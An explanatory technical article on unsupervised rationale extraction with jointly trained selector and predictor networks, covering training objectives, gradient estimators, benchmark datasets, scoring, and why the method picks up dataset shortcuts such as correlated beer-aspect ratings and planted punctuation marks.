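# Unsupervised rationale extraction with a jointly trained selector and predictor, and why it picks up dataset shortcuts

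## What is unsupervised rationale extraction, and what is a shortcut?

Unsupervised rationale extraction is a way to build a text classifier that shows which words produced each prediction. It uses two neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights to fit examples). The selector picks a few words of the input, and the predictor receives only those words and outputs a label, such as "positive" or "negative". Both networks learn from texts with correct labels. The method is called "unsupervised" because nothing in the training material marks which words are the reasons for a label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the method in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and it is abbreviated RNP after the paper's title. They called the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". Other papers call the selector an "extractor".

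*Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hostile film review. The reviewer mentions that the film has "received a lukewarm response on review sites", then calls it disappointing and overlong and complains about the screenplay. A basic selector-predictor pair correctly labelled the review negative, but the selector had kept the remark about review sites as part of the rationale. A lukewarm response from other people does not make a film bad, and plenty of viewers enjoy films with poor ratings.

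The rationale is whatever the selector keeps, whether or not it contains any good reasons. The selector gives the i-th word of a text a value mᵢ of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). If xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents that word inside the network, the rationale is the sequence m₁x₁, …, mₙxₙ, so a dropped word becomes a row of zeros. The gold rationale consists of the words that human annotators marked as the reason for the label. In the film review, these are "disappointing and overlong film" and "drags it down is its screenplay". The remark about review sites is in the rationale but not in the gold rationale.

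Yue and colleagues call such a remark a shortcut because it correlates strongly with the label but people would not accept it as a reason. A fuller name is dataset shortcut, since the correlation holds in the data at hand and may not hold elsewhere. Bad films tend to get bad ratings, so the remark is decent evidence about the label. People reject it as a reason, but that judgement is debatable here, because the opinion of many viewers is at least weak evidence about a film. In a clearer example from the same paper, the selector kept the statement in a glowing review of *Amadeus* that Mozart is a famous musician, which has no bearing on the merits of a film about him.

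Shortcuts also make classifiers less reliable on new data. Yue and colleagues trained an unsupervised selector and predictor on long film reviews by ordinary viewers. The pair's labels scored 85.3 out of 100 on similar reviews from the film website IMDB. On SST-2, a set of concise reviews by experts, they scored 45.3, about what guessing would give. A comparison model that had learned from human-marked reasons for a quarter of its training texts dropped much less, from 89.5 on IMDB to 75.9 on SST-2. SST-2 also differs from the training reviews in length and style, which may explain some of the unsupervised pair's drop, but the gap between the two models suggests that shortcuts explain a good part of it.

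### Why people wanted such models

Lei and colleagues were concerned with fields such as medicine, where a doctor needs to check the basis for a prediction that guides treatment. An ordinary neural network provides little to check. Lei and colleagues therefore required a rationale to be short enough for a person to read and sufficient, meaning that the predictor produces nearly the same output from the rationale as from the full text.

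A word that the selector drops never reaches the predictor, so it cannot have contributed to what the predictor computes from the rationale. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this property "certification of exclusion" and contrast it with attention weights, the graded emphasis that many networks place on the words of an input. A word with a low attention weight can still affect the output. Post-hoc tools, which explain a finished model from outside, also lack this guarantee. One of them, LIME, alters the input many times, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. The resulting estimate of which words mattered can be wrong.

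For this reason, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues wrote in *ERASER* (2019) that models of this kind give faithful explanations "by construction", meaning that the explanations report what the model actually used. Dai and Goebel repeat the argument in *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) for selectors and predictors built from BERT, a pretrained language model, and from vision transformers, where the selector keeps patches of an image instead of words. The film review meets this guarantee, because the predictor did receive the remark about review sites and the rationale includes it, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the selected words are good reasons for the prediction.

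The other attraction was cost. Labels are often free, because reviewers attach star ratings to their own texts, whereas someone has to sit down and mark reasons by hand. Yue and colleagues sort the existing methods by how much of this marking they need:

- Unsupervised extraction uses the labels alone.
- Supervised extraction uses gold rationales for all the training texts, and the selector learns to reproduce them while the predictor learns the labels.
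- Semi-supervised extraction uses gold rationales for a small part of the training texts and labels alone for the rest.

Supervision can have drawbacks besides the cost of paying annotators. In the supervised version that Yue and colleagues describe, the predictor reads the whole text, so there is no guarantee that the words outside the rationale had no effect on the prediction.

### The test material

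Unsupervised training needs no gold rationales, but testing does, and the field has relied on a few datasets that include them. The most common comes from BeerAdvocate, a website where users review beers. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected 1,586,259 of its reviews in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. Each review has separate ratings for look, smell, feel and taste, plus an overall rating. Papers on rationales usually call the first three appearance, aroma and palate. The reviews are well suited to testing rationale extraction because each text has several labels, and each label has its own reasons. A selector trained on the aroma ratings should pick the words about aroma and not, for example, those about the foam.

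McAuley and colleagues also needed to know which sentences discuss which aspect. They first hired anonymous crowd workers, whose answers matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases. They then recruited two people who could answer questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews, 9,245 sentences in all, and they agreed almost completely (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Later work on rationales treats these labels as gold. However, they record what a sentence is about rather than why the rating is high or low, so a neutral remark on the colour of the beer counts as gold for appearance. They also cover whole sentences, while selectors pick single words.

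A beer that smells good usually tastes good too, and Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs of ratings, with a maximum of 79.1% between taste and the overall score. Praise for the taste therefore predicts the aroma rating, which makes it a dataset shortcut. To weaken such links, they predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They did not use taste as a target because it remained too closely tied to the overall score. Both the raw and decorrelated versions of the data have circulated since, and a score on BeerAdvocate is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) chose the decorrelated version for *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* because they wanted to study failures that occur without shortcuts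 in the data.

Hotel reviews from TripAdvisor are the usual second test. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, took the ratings for location, cleanliness and service, counted more than three stars as positive and fewer than three as negative, and had annotators mark the reasons in 200 reviews per aspect. They remark that such marks are subjective and often vary from one annotator to the next. Liu and colleagues give the sizes of the beer and hotel sets as they used them:

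| Reviews and aspect | Training reviews per class | Annotated reviews, positive / negative | Gold words as share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer, aroma | 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer, palate | 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel, location | 7,236 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel, service | 50,742 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 75,049 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

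The annotated beer reviews are almost all positive; for appearance, only 13 of 936 are negative. If a selector worked well on positive reviews but badly on negative ones, its score on the beer sets would barely drop, and only the hotel sets would reveal the problem.

ERASER, the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, puts seven datasets with human-marked reasons into one format. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts, answering questions about a passage and reading reports of clinical trials. Average text length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words) across the datasets. The film reviews, including the lukewarm one, average 774 tokens. Annotators marked phrases in the reviews, but whole sentences in most of the other datasets.

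### Scoring a rationale

Accuracy measures how often the predicted label is correct. To evaluate the rationale, researchers compare it word by word with the gold rationale. Precision is the share of selected words that are gold, and recall is the share of gold words that the selector picked. Rationale F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

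In the lukewarm review, the selector kept 13 words: "received a lukewarm response on review sites" (seven) and "was a disappointing and overlong film" (six). The gold rationale has ten words, four in the phrase about the disappointing film and six in the complaint about the screenplay. The selection and the gold rationale share four words, "disappointing and overlong film".

- Precision is 4 ÷ 13, or 31%.
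- Recall is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.
- Rationale F1 is 35%.

If the selector had left out the remark about review sites, precision would have risen to 4 ÷ 6 and F1 to 50%. Selecting all 43 words of the excerpt would have given a precision of 10 ÷ 43 and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 38%, which is higher than the actual selection's F1. Because selecting more text can raise F1, papers report the share of text selected next to F1, and a comparison between two methods is fair only when they select about the same amount.

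Conversely, precision alone can make a selector look better than it is. Lei and colleagues reported that their selector chose 7% of the text for aroma, and that 95% of the chosen words were in sentences about aroma. If gold words make up 15.6% of these reviews, as in the table, this selection can cover at most about 45% of the gold words.

On the ERASER film reviews, the basic unsupervised selector and predictor that Yue and colleagues trained scored 87.0 for labels and 28.1 for rationale F1. By comparison, DeYoung and colleagues found that individual annotators matched the majority marking on these reviews with an F1 of about 80. So the model usually labelled the review correctly but mostly selected different words from those a person would mark. Rationale F1 measures agreement with people, though, not whether the rationale shows what the model actually used.

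A selector and predictor with this profile may be relying on dataset shortcuts, which are cues, like the lukewarm reception, that already correlate with the label in the data. Or they may be relying on a selector-made cue, which is a pattern that carries no information about the label in the data but becomes informative because the selector picks it for one class and not the other. The lone full stop in one of Liu and colleagues' beer reviews is an example.

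## How are the two models trained together without gold rationales?

The selector and the predictor both learn from a single number per review, the loss on the prediction they produce together, with no separate score for the choice of words. When the loss is high, training shifts the selector towards other words and the predictor towards a different output for the words it received.

### From a review to a cost

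In the version of Lei and colleagues, a review passes through five steps:

1. The selector processes the whole review, forwards and backwards, and gives each word a score aᵢ.
2. A sigmoid function turns the score into a keep probability between 0 and 1, pᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aᵢ)).
3. A random draw sets the mask value mᵢ to 1 with probability pᵢ, and to 0 otherwise.
4. The predictor receives the masked review, written m⊙x, and outputs a rating.
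5. The cost adds the error of that rating to two penalties on the mask.

The selector processes the whole review before it picks anything, so its probability of keeping a comma can depend on an adjective forty words away. The simplest selector then draws each choice independently, using these probabilities. Lei and colleagues also built a recurrent selector, in which each draw depends on the earlier ones. This makes it easier to keep phrases together and to avoid picking the same word twice.

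Training looks for the network weights that minimise the expected cost over the training set:

minimise over θ and φ: Σ E[ L(y, f(m⊙x)) + λ₁ Σᵢ mᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| ]

- θ stands for the selector's weights, which determine the keep probabilities, and φ for the weights of the predictor f.
- The outer sum runs over all training reviews x with their correct labels y.
- E is the average over all masks m, each weighted by the probability that the selector draws it.
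- L is the prediction loss. Lei and colleagues used the squared difference between the predicted and the true rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Later classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label.
- λ₁ is the price of each word kept.
- λ₂ is the price of each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

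Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out that without such penalties the selector could keep the entire text, which would turn the pair into an ordinary classifier. But the right penalty weights are hard to guess. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice that. With λ₁ at 0.0003, selecting ten words adds 0.003 to the loss, about a third of the squared error (0.0087) that their predictor made on full reviews.

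Most later versions therefore set a target length instead. Liu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues penalise the difference between the share of words kept and a chosen share, while *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) applies no penalty until the rationale exceeds a set length. The choice of penalty can greatly affect rationale quality. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) compared penalties on beer reviews, using models that select whole sentences and extract a fixed share of them at test time. Rationale F1 was 48.2 with no length penalty. A plain penalty per sentence lowered it to 28.6, while a penalty applied only above a threshold gave 49.3. Their own penalty, which pulls each keep probability towards a preset value, gave 53.1.

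### Why sampling blocks the gradient

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which computes the gradient, or how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This works for the predictor because a small change in its weights changes its output slightly. It fails for the selector because of the random draw. If a word has a keep probability of 0.600 and the draw keeps it, raising the probability to 0.601 almost never changes the outcome, so the measured effect on the loss is zero. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes the derivative of such a binary unit as zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold.

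The expected cost changes smoothly with the keep probabilities, but computing it exactly requires running the predictor on every possible mask. The average BeerAdvocate review has 145 words, which gives 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, or about 4 × 10⁴³.

Lei and colleagues used the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE, which needs only a few sampled masks. Write C(m) for the cost of a mask, p(m) for the probability that the selector draws it, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the selector's weights. Once the mask is fixed, C(m) does not depend on those weights, so:

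∇ Σ p(m) C(m) = Σ C(m) ∇p(m) = Σ p(m) C(m) ∇log p(m) = E[ C(m) ∇log p(m) ]

The middle step uses the rule ∇log p = ∇p ÷ p. The result is again an average over masks, so we can estimate it by averaging a few samples, without differentiating through the draw. With independent draws, the estimated gradient for a word's score aᵢ is (mᵢ − pᵢ) × C(m). Bengio and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true gradient.

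### One training step

For example, suppose the five-word review "lovely smell but flat head" has a positive label for aroma. The penalty is 0.05 per word and 0.10 per switch. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The selector draws two masks. Mask A keeps "lovely smell", and the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.8. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, two words cost 0.10 and one switch costs 0.10, for a total of 0.42. Mask B keeps "flat head", and the predictor gives "positive" only 0.3. The cross-entropy is 1.20 and the penalties are the same, for a total of 1.40. Training averages the two gradients and moves each score in the opposite direction, here with a step size of 1. (A real selector adjusts the weights that produce the scores, so changing one word's score also affects others.)

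| Word | Keep probability | Gradient from mask A | Gradient from mask B | Average | New keep probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.60 | +0.17 | −0.84 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| smell | 0.50 | +0.21 | −0.70 | −0.25 | 0.56 |
| but | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.23 |
| flat | 0.40 | −0.17 | +0.84 | +0.34 | 0.32 |
| head | 0.30 | −0.13 | +0.98 | +0.43 | 0.22 |

The step helps because it makes "lovely" and "smell" more likely and "flat" and "head" less likely. Mask A alone would have made "lovely smell" less likely, even though it was the better choice, because every cost is positive and a positive cost lowers the probability of the words the mask kept. The improvement comes entirely from the comparison with mask B. The word "but" also became more likely purely through sampling noise, since neither mask kept it. Subtracting a baseline of 0.91, roughly the average cost, from both costs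 would remove almost all of that increase. A constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and Lei and colleagues suggested this kind of variance reduction to make training more stable.

The predictor learns from the same two masks by backpropagation. The gradient on its score for "positive" is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for "lovely smell" and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for "flat head". The larger update therefore pushes it to predict "positive" from "flat head", which has nothing to do with aroma. Over many reviews, these updates cancel out only if the selector keeps "flat head" about equally often in positive and negative reviews.

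### Gradients with less noise

A single loss provides the feedback on every word in the mask, which becomes a serious problem in long texts. Jang, Gu and Poole note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) that the variance of the score-function gradient grows linearly with the number of sampled values. Paranjape and colleagues found this gradient "quite unstable" for rationales and switched to the Gumbel-softmax method, which is now standard.

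Gumbel-softmax replaces the draw with a smooth formula and takes its randomness from outside the network. For a choice between keeping and dropping, the mask value becomes

sᵢ = sigmoid( (aᵢ + g₁ − g₀) ÷ τ )

where g₁ and g₀ are random numbers from a fixed distribution (each is −ln(−ln u), with u uniform between 0 and 1) and τ is a setting called the temperature. Since sᵢ changes smoothly with aᵢ, backpropagation works again. The predictor's gradient also supplies separate feedback for each word, where the score-function method has only one cost for the whole mask.

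The drawback is that sᵢ is a fraction. Suppose "lovely" has a keep probability of 0.60 and g₁ − g₀ is 0.4. The mask value is then 0.54 at a temperature of 5, 0.69 at 1 and 0.9997 at 0.1. High temperatures give steady gradients but blurred masks, so the predictor receives a weakened copy of nearly every word during training. Low temperatures give nearly binary masks but noisy gradients. A common compromise is to start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. Dai and Goebel go from 5 to 0.1, whereas Liu and colleagues stay at 1.

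Straight-through estimation gives the predictor a binary mask, but the backward pass treats each mask value as if it were continuous. In the original form, which Bengio and colleagues tested, the gradient at the mask value goes directly to the score. Jang and colleagues combined this with Gumbel-softmax, rounding sᵢ for the predictor and using the unrounded value for the gradient. Dai and Goebel train their selectors this way. The gradient is biased because it uses the effect of a tiny change in the mask value to estimate the effect of adding or removing the whole word. The estimate is inaccurate if the predictor's output doesn't change linearly between those two states.

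Jang and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which a network with 200 binary units completes the lower half of a handwritten digit. The loss was 72.0 with the score-function gradient, 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 with its straight-through form. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 2.7 for straight-through gradients and 7.4 for ReinMax, a related estimator with less bias. They designed two estimators to reduce ReinMax's noise and tested them on generative models, so the benefit for rationale extraction is unknown.

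Bastings and colleagues took another route and changed the distribution of the mask values. Their HardKuma distribution starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose two shape parameters a and b the selector sets for each word:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch the result to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
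3. Clip everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1.

When a and b are both 0.5, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1, and the rest are fractions. The selector can therefore drop a word completely and still learn by backpropagation. The expected number of words kept also has an exact formula, so Bastings and colleagues could adjust the length penalty automatically during training until the selector kept a preset share of the text. When they tried the same adjustment with ordinary binary draws, training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word. The drawback of HardKuma is that some words stay partly selected, even at test time if a fraction is the most likely outcome.

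### The beer results of 2016

Lei and colleagues trained their method on the decorrelated data and tested it on the annotated beer reviews. The table shows precision as a percentage, and its last two rows are later results from Bastings and colleagues. Every method selected 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on single words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
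| Attention, highest-weighted words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| RNP, independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| RNP, recurrent draws | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| RNP, reimplemented by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These numbers were impressive for a method trained without annotated rationales. Precision was low in the first rounds of training and rose after a period of trial and error, which is consistent with two networks that initially provide each other with little useful training signal. The increase in palate precision from 80.5 to 89.8 with HardKuma suggests that noisy training caused part of the original error, although HardKuma also changed how the model controls rationale length.

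However, the gold labels for these reviews mark whole sentences by topic, so this precision measures only the share of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect. The scores show that the selector found the right part of the review, but not that it found the reasons for the rating.

With pretrained networks, the pair can now predict almost as well as a classifier that has the full text. On IMDB film reviews, Dai and Goebel's BERT-based pair was 91.2% accurate with about 10% of the text, against 91.4% for BERT with all of it. Smaller networks lose more accuracy, especially on images. The smallest vision transformer they tested fell from 96.8% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when given only 15% of each image. Dai and Goebel attribute this to a "chicken and egg" problem, in which the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which features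 matter, but the predictor only becomes competent with good selections.

### What the objective rewards

Apart from the penalties, RNP with a cross-entropy loss searches for the selection that carries the most information about the label. This is the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) states as maximising I(Y;Z) over the permitted masks, where Y is the label and Z the rationale. Methods such as L2X and INVASE apply the same design to images and tables.

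Mutual information is the uncertainty about the label that the rationale removes:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or its uncertainty before anyone sees the text, and H(Y|Z) is the entropy that remains once the rationale is known. The training labels are fixed, so the selector cannot change H(Y), and maximising I(Y;Z) means minimising H(Y|Z).

Nobody can compute H(Y|Z) directly for real text, and cross-entropy takes its place. Liu and colleagues give the short proof. If P(Y|Z) is the true distribution of labels for a given rationale and Q(Y|Z) is the predictor's output, then

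cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + KL( P(Y|Z) ‖ Q(Y|Z) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. With a perfect predictor, the cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z), and the selector can reduce it further only by choosing a more informative rationale.

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, so H(Y) is 1 bit, and the selected words always leave a 90% chance of one label and 10% of the other. H(Y|Z) is then 0.47 bits, and the rationale carries 0.53 bits of information about the label. If the predictor outputs 80% where the true probability is 90%, the cross-entropy is 0.52 bits, and the extra 0.05 bits come from the predictor's own error. Words that leave the chances at 50–50 carry no information about the label, and no predictor can get the cross-entropy below 1 bit with them.

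The equivalence holds only when the predictor is as good as possible for the rationales it receives. During training it usually isn't, and an informative selection can have a high loss because the predictor hasn't yet learned to use it. The squared error used in 2016 gives a similar criterion, since its lowest possible value is the variance in the ratings that the rationale leaves unexplained. Under either loss, the selector's reward depends on how well the selected words predict the label, and no term in the objective measures whether they are the reason for it.

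## Why does training for accuracy accept a dataset shortcut?

*Invariant Rationalization* uses a small artificial dataset, in which one cause and two shortcuts predict the label equally well, to show how little the training objective distinguishes a cause from a shortcut.

### Three equally good predictors

Each text in this dataset has three features, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and a label Y. All of them are either 0 or 1, and they arise in this order:

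1. X₁ is 1 in half of the texts.
2. Y copies X₁ with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value, so X₁ is the cause of the label.
3. X₂ copies Y with probability 0.9, so it is an effect of the label.
4. X₃ takes the value of X₁ and X₂ when they agree, and a coin flip decides it when they differ. It has no direct link to Y.

X₁ predicts Y correctly 90% of the time by construction. For X₂, Bayes' rule gives P(Y=1 | X₂=1) = 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. If Y is 1, then X₁ and X₂ are each 1 with probability 0.9, independently of each other. Both are 1 in 81% of cases, both are 0 in 1%, and they differ in 18%. X₃ is 1 whenever both are 1 and half the time when they differ, so it is 1 in 81% + 9% = 90% of cases. By Bayes' rule, Y therefore matches X₃ with probability 0.9.

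Each feature alone therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the label. If the selector may keep only one feature, and keeps the same one in every text, the MMI criterion ranks all three equally. More training data would not break the tie, because it comes from the true probabilities. A small change to those probabilities can also put the shortcut ahead. If Y copied X₁ with probability 0.85, X₁ would carry only 0.39 bits while X₂ still carried 0.53, and MMI would favor an effect of the label over its cause.

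When a shortcut and the real reason predict the label equally well, training may also favour whichever is easier to learn in practice. The loss includes the predictor's error, and a predictor probably learns a cue with one fixed form, such as a comma, faster than a reason that reviewers word in hundreds of ways. Selecting the shortcut could therefore give a lower loss early in training, even if the real reason carries more information.

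### Room for a second feature

With a larger budget, the selector can keep the cause and a shortcut together. The same probabilities give these values:

| Features kept | Information about the label | Accuracy of the best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Any one feature | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.61 bits | 90% |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.61 bits | 90% |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.74 bits | 90% |
| All three | 0.74 bits | 90% |

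X₁ and X₂ agree in 82% of texts, and the label then matches them 98.8% of the time. In the other 18% they disagree, and the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Using both leaves accuracy at 90% but reduces the lowest possible cross-entropy from 0.47 to 0.26 bits, because the predictor can give a high probability to the label they indicate when they agree and 50% to each label when they disagree. Adding the shortcut to the true cause therefore lowers the selector's training loss whenever this reduction exceeds the length penalty for the extra words.

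Setting a target length for the rationale makes the selector more likely to pick up a shortcut. If the penalty applies to rationales shorter than the target as well as longer ones, and the real reason takes up four words of a ten-word target, the selector has to choose six more words to avoid the penalty. The words that lower the loss most are those that add the most information about the label, so shortcuts are good candidates.

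Yue and colleagues assume that a well-trained unsupervised model "inevitably" mixes gold words with shortcuts. The lukewarm film review fits this, but "inevitably" is too strong, because a strict enough length limit in the artificial dataset would leave room for only one feature, and that feature could be the cause of the label rather than the shortcut.

### The same pattern in a beer review

*Invariant Rationalization* matches the three features to sentences in a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer, with a positive rating for smell:

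- X₁ is the sentence about the smell, which mentions "tons of earthy aromas, grass and some lemon peel".
- X₂ is the overall verdict, "nice and crisp with good drinkability". A good smell contributes to a good verdict, so the verdict follows from the smell rating.
- X₃ is the sentence about the palate, with its "lactic sourness" and citrus notes. It doesn't bear on the smell rating directly, but beers that smell good tend to taste good.

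All three sentences predict a positive smell rating, but only the first explains it. The causal labels are a simplification. A reviewer smells the beer, forms an opinion, and then writes the sentence and gives the rating, so both are effects of that opinion. The sentences are also less cleanly separated than in the artificial dataset. For example, the palate sentence in this review begins "similar to the aroma", so it also contains some information about the smell.

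Lei and colleagues warned from the start that a model trained directly on the full beer data "can be confused" by the correlated ratings, so they built the decorrelated sets. They stopped adding reviews to each set when the correlation within it began to rise sharply.

The precision of up to 96% in their experiments therefore comes from data in which they had already weakened the main shortcut by hand. They could do this because they knew what the shortcut was and had a separate rating for each aspect. Most datasets have neither a known shortcut nor separate ratings. Film reviews, for example, have no separate score for what other critics thought, so this procedure could not weaken the link between a lukewarm reception and a negative label.

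### Commas in film reviews

To test whether RNP picks up shortcuts, *Invariant Rationalization* added a punctuation mark to the start of each IMDB film review. (The preprint has a mark at the start of every sentence, but the published version has one per review.) A positive review received a comma with probability α and a full stop otherwise. For negative reviews, the marks were swapped. Like X₂, the mark depends on the label but is not a reason for it.

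The training reviews were split in half, with α at 0.9 in one half and 0.7 in the other, so the mark indicated the correct label in 80% of them. This single token therefore carried about 0.28 bits of information about the label. In the validation data, α was 0.5, so the mark was useless. In the test data, α was 0.1 in one half and 0.3 in the other, so the mark indicated the wrong label 80% of the time.

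| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews with the mark in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| Ordinary classifier, full text | 82.90% | 78.00% | 100% by definition |

RNP selected the planted mark in more than three quarters of the test reviews. Its accuracy fell when the mark became misleading, which suggests that the predictor relied on the mark, though selection alone doesn't prove this. The mark wasn't the main basis for the predictions, because RNP was right in 72% of the test reviews and a predictor that used only the mark would have been right in 20%. The selector and predictor apparently combined real evidence with the shortcut, as in the case where the selector keeps both X₁ and X₂. Better selections were available, since the paper's proposed invariance method never chose the mark and scored 87.05% on the test reviews.

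The experiment is artificial, and its shortcut is unusually easy to learn because it is always one of two tokens in the same position. The experiment shows that RNP will use such a cue, but it doesn't measure how often real data contain one.

The researchers left out a rival method, the three-player version of RNP, because they expected its design to make it fail. It adds a second predictor to stop the selector and the first predictor from passing the label through meaningless tokens. The second predictor reads only the words the selector has dropped, and the selector is trained to make it as inaccurate as possible. If the selector dropped the punctuation mark, the second predictor could use it to guess the label. This training would therefore make the shortcut problem worse, because it pushes the selector to include every dataset shortcut in the rationale.

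### Beer reviews with strong correlations

The second test in *Invariant Rationalization* uses shortcuts that were already in the reviews. It reverses the procedure of Lei and colleagues by training on the reviews in which an aspect's rating is easiest to predict from the ratings of the other aspects. For each aspect, the training set has 5,000 reviews from roughly the most predictable quarter and 5,000 from the next quarter, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. The validation reviews come from the less predictable half, where the shortcuts are weaker.

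The selector had to keep one unbroken span of 10, 20 or 30 words, because the rival methods had done much worse with adjustable length penalties. The rationale scores below come from the annotated beer reviews.

| Aspect | Words kept | RNP accuracy | RNP rationale F1 | Three-player accuracy | Three-player rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 75.2 | 8.1 | 77.6 | 9.5 |
| Appearance | 20 | 77.7 | 12.3 | 82.6 | 14.5 |
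| Appearance | 30 | 81.7 | 29.3 | 80.6 | 14.0 |
| Aroma | 10 | 75.3 | 20.3 | 80.8 | 32.6 |
| Aroma | 20 | 78.9 | 34.3 | 83.0 | 35.8 |
| Aroma | 30 | 83.1 | 48.0 | 84.4 | 39.7 |
| Palate | 10 | 75.0 | 21.4 | 76.6 | 10.7 |
| Palate | 20 | 77.1 | 21.6 | 79.8 | 22.6 |
| Palate | 30 | 78.6 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 28.2 |

When limited to selecting ten words, RNP classified appearance correctly in 75.2% of the validation reviews, but its rationale F1 was 8.07. The length limit explains part of this low score. The reported precision and recall imply that the gold rationale averaged about 23 words, so even a perfect ten-word span would have scored only about 60.

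Precision does not have this ceiling, and RNP's was 13.5%. About 18.5% of the words in the annotated reviews are gold for appearance, so a selector that had learned nothing and picked spans at random would have scored slightly higher. A score below chance, together with 75% accuracy, suggests that RNP had learned to select text about something else. For aroma and palate, its precision with ten words was about twice the chance level, so the shortcut did not replace the real reasons as much.

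Accuracy was also a poor guide to which rationale was better. On palate with ten words, the three-player method was more accurate than RNP (76.6% against 75.0%), but its rationale F1 was half as high. On aroma with 30 words, it was again more accurate but had the worse rationale. Accuracy was also a poor guide on appearance with ten words, where the invariance method had an F1 of 29.4 but almost the same accuracy as RNP, at 75.65%.

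RNP's appearance precision had been around 95% on the decorrelated reviews. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the later experiment used far fewer training reviews, predicted classes instead of ratings, and forced the selector to keep a single span. These differences probably explain some of the drop. The researchers also report that HardKuma, the most precise method on the decorrelated reviews, failed in this harder setting, although they used it unmodified and didn't restrict it to one span.

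Low agreement with the gold sentences doesn't show what the selector picked instead. It might have picked a sentence about another aspect, which would be a dataset shortcut, or a meaningless fragment that serves as a selector-made cue, which is the failure Liu and colleagues studied. The beer scores count both errors the same way.

*Invariant Rationalization* therefore includes a test with human readers. Each method selected 10, 20 or 30 words from each of 400 held-out reviews for each of the three aspects. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one rationale at a time, with the rest of the review hidden, and guessed which aspect it was about. If a selector trained on smell ratings had picked a sentence about taste, the worker would probably answer "palate" and be marked wrong. Workers guessed most accurately from the invariance method's rationales at every length, which agrees with the results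 from the gold sentences.

This test has an advantage over the old sentence labels because readers judge the rationale itself. But like those labels, it measures only the topic, and a reader could guess wrong either because the rationale is a meaningless fragment or because it is about the wrong aspect.

### Don't all classifiers learn shortcuts?

This reliance on shortcuts may not be specific to rationale extraction. In the punctuation test, the ordinary classifier also lost accuracy when the marks became misleading, falling from 82.9% to 78.0%, while RNP fell from 78.9% to 72.25%. The drops are similar (4.9 and 6.7 points), and most of the accuracy gap between the two models was already present in the validation data, where the marks carried no information.

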